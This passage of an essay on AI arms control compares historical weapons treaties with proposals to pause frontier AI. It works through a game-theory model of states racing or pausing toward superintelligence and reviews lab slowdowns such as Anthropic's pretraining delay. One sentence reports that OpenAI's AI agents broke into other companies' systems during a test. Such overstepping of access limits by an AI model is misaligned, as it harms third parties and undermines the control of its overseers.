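The treaty provided for no inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) suggests that governments may have expected to monitor each other without them, since a battleship takes years to build in an open shipyard. Observers could count ships but could not verify their tonnage, and Japan built cruisers well over the permitted 10,000 tons. Competition also moved to whatever the treaty left open. Britain and the United States competed in cruisers until a further treaty in 1930, and navies turned unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which mattered more in the next war. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was withdrawing, and the limits expired two years later. Huntington blames the withdrawal on the nationalists who had come to power in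 Tokyo rather than on the unequal ratio, which earlier Japanese governments had tolerated.

In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States limited themselves to two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. An effective missile defence would have given a country something close to a decisive advantage, because that country could have attacked without fearing retaliation. But neither side expected to win the contest, because interceptors were unreliable and the other side could overwhelm them by building more missiles, which cost less.

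Each country used its own satellites to check on the other. The large radars that guide interceptors are hard to hide, and in 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and tore the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea. By then Russia was too weak to threaten a matching build-up, though it later developed weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo to get around American defences.

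President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, three years before a treaty banned them worldwide. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban also drew on an ancient taboo against poison.

The ban on biological weapons had no inspectors. Governments that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the work, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The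 ban is still in force without inspections. Most countries have kept to it, but it failed to stop the Soviet Union, one of the two states that mattered most. Biological weapons laboratories resemble AI projects more closely than shipyards do, since they are small, easy to hide and useful for civilian research.

**Blinding lasers, 1995.** The parties to the convention that now hosts the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. China had just put one on the market and the US armed forces were developing others, but no army depended on them yet. Armies gave up little, because they could keep lasers that dazzle an enemy briefly. This ban has no inspection system either, although doctors would probably notice a wave of similar eye injuries. It has held for three decades. Scharre and Lamberth point out that it covers what a laser is meant to do rather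 than its technical details, so better lasers have not made it obsolete.

### What successful limits had in common

Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against the harm it does, and usually give more weight to military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, yet states have largely stopped using gas and kept their nuclear weapons, because gas is much less useful. A limit is easier to keep if it is clear, armies can obey it in battle, each side can see what the other is doing, and few states have to agree.

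A complete ban on a weapon usually works better than a rule about how it may be used. Before the Second World War, governments tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities while keeping submarines and bombers. Both rules collapsed in wartime. More complicated limits, such as those on missile defence, worked when they bound only two states and applied in peacetime. Whether a limit was legally binding made little difference. Governments broke binding treaties and kept some informal understandings, depending largely on whether they feared retaliation in kind.

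A ban on all military AI would be hopeless, much like a late 19th-century promise to fight without industrial technology. Scharre and Lamberth therefore look for limits on particular uses. The table applies their conditions to three proposals. Its ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Proposed limit | Military value given up | How clear the line is | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|
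| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Low, if the state's weapons can survive an attack | Clear for the launch, less so for warning systems | Nine |
| Human approval of every attack | High in a fast war | Unclear, because an officer can approve without judging | Most large armed forces |
| A pause in training more capable models | Very high, if the winner takes all | Fairly clear, if states agree on a computing limit | Two at first, more later |

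Requiring human approval of every attack looks most like the failed rules on submarines. A pause in training is more like the treaties of 1922 and 1972, which limited very valuable weapons by binding a few states in peacetime. Anthropic has mentioned the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But the 1987 treaty on those missiles bound only two countries, covered visible weapons and placed inspectors at the factory gate, and it still ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

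Winner-takes-all beliefs make each of these limits harder to achieve. They raise the apparent value of the weapon and weaken the fear of a response in kind. Japan could respond to American battleships by building its own, but a state that expected its rival to become unbeatable would not count on getting a chance to respond.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

A state has less reason to race for a weapon that might destroy it. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between laboratories assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when two self-interested states would hold off from building superintelligence.

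Each state chooses to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that people lose control of its AI, which harms both states equally. If the winner paused, there is no such risk. Pausing slows a state down but does not take it out of the contest, so someone still builds superintelligence in the end. A safe win is worth 1. The result also depends on four variables:

- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so it gets nothing when W is 1.
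- C is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- Δ is the leader's head start in capability.
- σ is uncertainty. When σ is small, a slight advantage in speed or ability almost guarantees victory.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, σ is 0.1, and C is 1, which means a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 percent. The table gives one state's expected payoff, calculated from the paper's formulas.

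| What the two states do | Strong stakes (W = 1) | Weak stakes (W = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.57 |

With strong stakes, the states face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. With weak stakes, neither gains by breaking a joint pause, because even the loser of a race gets 0.7, which a disaster would take away. Mistrust could still lead to a race, because a state that expects its rival to race does slightly better by racing too, with a payoff of 0.57 rather than 0.55.

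Fear of disaster can have the same effect as lower stakes. A state keeps to a joint pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the 85 percent chance that a racing winner keeps control, P is the state's chance of winning if both pause, and C is the harm from a disaster. With strong stakes and equal ability, a joint pause is stable only if C is at least 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, a joint race is also stable. Above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced. With weak stakes, a joint pause is stable at any value of C, and a state should pause whatever its rival does once C passes about 2.

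More uncertainty also makes a pause easier to sustain. If σ doubles to 0.2, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning only to 68 percent, and the threshold with strong stakes drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. A gap in capability makes a pause harder to sustain. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time after a joint pause, it keeps to the pause once C reaches 0.4, but the follower does so only once C reaches 2.8, because the follower gives up less by breaking the agreement. This suggests that China would be harder to persuade than the United States in the present race, and that American chip controls could make it harder still by widening the gap.

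The thresholds depend on invented inputs. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15, with strong stakes and σ at 0.1, C would have to reach 2.9. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always builds it, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner. A pause in the model also removes all risk, though no real pause would be certain to do so. They acknowledge other gaps: states move only once, the race ends with the first superintelligence, and a state needs some way to check its rival before self-interest is enough to keep it from racing.

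In practice, leaders act on the harm they expect. Roussel and colleagues argue that this expected harm is rising, citing opinion polls, warnings from researchers, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the evidence comes from Western countries, so readers can infer little from it about how Xi Jinping would compare losing control of AI with losing to the United States. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

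### Slowing down alone

According to the table, with strong stakes a state gets 0.06 by pausing alone and 0.28 by joining the race. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down.

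Some companies have slowed down on their own. Sam Altman said OpenAI had been forced to pause its model training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems during a test last summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic delayed training without such an incident. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in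 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever its staff discover before January.

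If the estimate is right, the delay also reduces Anthropic's technical lead very little, so a rival gains almost nothing from it. Separately, Anthropic might lose customers by releasing a model later. If better security stops a foreign intelligence service from copying the next model, the six-week delay will have protected far more of the lead than it used up.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new model is held back, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which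 is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

### Spending a lead on safety

A country that leads the race could show restraint without losing its lead. If it were seven months ahead, it could spend three months on testing and security and still be four months ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

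But no single company holds that lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped all its research for three months, another American company would probably take the lead, and the world would be no safer. Fudan University summarises a proposal based on this objection, under which laboratories would pause only if those in several countries stopped together and checked one another. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary slowdowns are a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

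A government could use its country's lead to slow AI development by limiting all its companies at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Chinese laboratories would use the slowdown to catch up, at a speed that would depend partly on how much they rely on copying. A laboratory that distils American models would have nothing new to distil during an American pause, while one that makes its own discoveries would gain about a month for every month the Americans waited.

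For much of the 19th century, the British navy's policy was to let rivals be the first to introduce anything that would make its own ships obsolete, and then to outbuild them. France began building armoured warships in 1858, two years before Britain launched its first. By May 1861 France had 15 built or under construction and Britain had seven. Five years later Britain was ahead by 19 to 13. The policy worked because Britain had more industry and because France did not attack while it was ahead. The United States, with more chips than China, might recover from a Chinese lead in the same way, unless even a brief lead in AI proved decisive.

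A follower may also distrust the leader's motives. Between 1912 and 1914, Winston Churchill repeatedly offered Germany a pause in naval construction, but the Germans saw the offers only as an attempt to freeze British superiority. Amodei wants safety talks with China but also wants to keep the export controls that hold it back, so Beijing could reasonably see the talks as a similar attempt to freeze an American lead. In 1922, by contrast, Washington got Japan to sign the naval treaty by giving up something Japan cared about.

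Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. They disagree largely about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, while Amodei believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so even one extra year would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.
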